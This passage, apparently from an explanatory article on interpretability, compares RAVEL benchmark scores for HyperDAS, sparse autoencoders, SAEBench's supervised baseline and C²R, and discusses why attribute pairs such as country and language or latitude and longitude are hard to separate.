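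Scores have risen since. *HyperDAS* (2025), which trains a second network to choose the edit, reports 82.4%, with a Cause of 70.8% and an Iso of 93.9%. The overall score averages the two, which can hide a failure on one of them. A stripped-down version almost never changed the target attribute, with a Cause of 0.8%, but still scored 49.1% overall.

Sparse autoencoders now score higher too. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports an overall score of 0.72 on Gemma-2-2B, with a Cause score of 0.70 and an Iso score of 0.74. The increase may not come mainly from better autoencoders, because the features were chosen differently. Huang and colleagues picked features that predicted an attribute. *SAEBench* (2025), the test suite behind the newer score, picks them by training on 7,000 examples of which answers should change and which should not. This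 is clearly an advantage in a test that measures the features' effects on answers, although the two scores aren't directly comparable because the models also differ. The autoencoders still score below the 0.87 that *SAEBench* reports for a supervised method that can also rotate the activations.

Cleaner features don't necessarily raise the RAVEL score. *C²R* (2026) reduces feature splitting, where several features share one concept, and absorption, where a specific feature takes over some of a general feature's cases. Its RAVEL score was about the same as an ordinary autoencoder's.

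Huang and colleagues found two pairs of attributes hard to separate with every supervised method they tried: country and language, and latitude and longitude. The model may be right to link country and language, because if Paris were in Japan, its residents would probably speak Japanese. As with the heater that warms a room, a test that penalises every side effect also penalises a model for correctly representing cause and effect. Latitude and longitude are the benchmark's closest equivalent to the coloured square's x and y. Neither causes the other, and Huang and colleagues list them among the least correlated of the city attributes, yet even with MDAS, changing one often changed the other.
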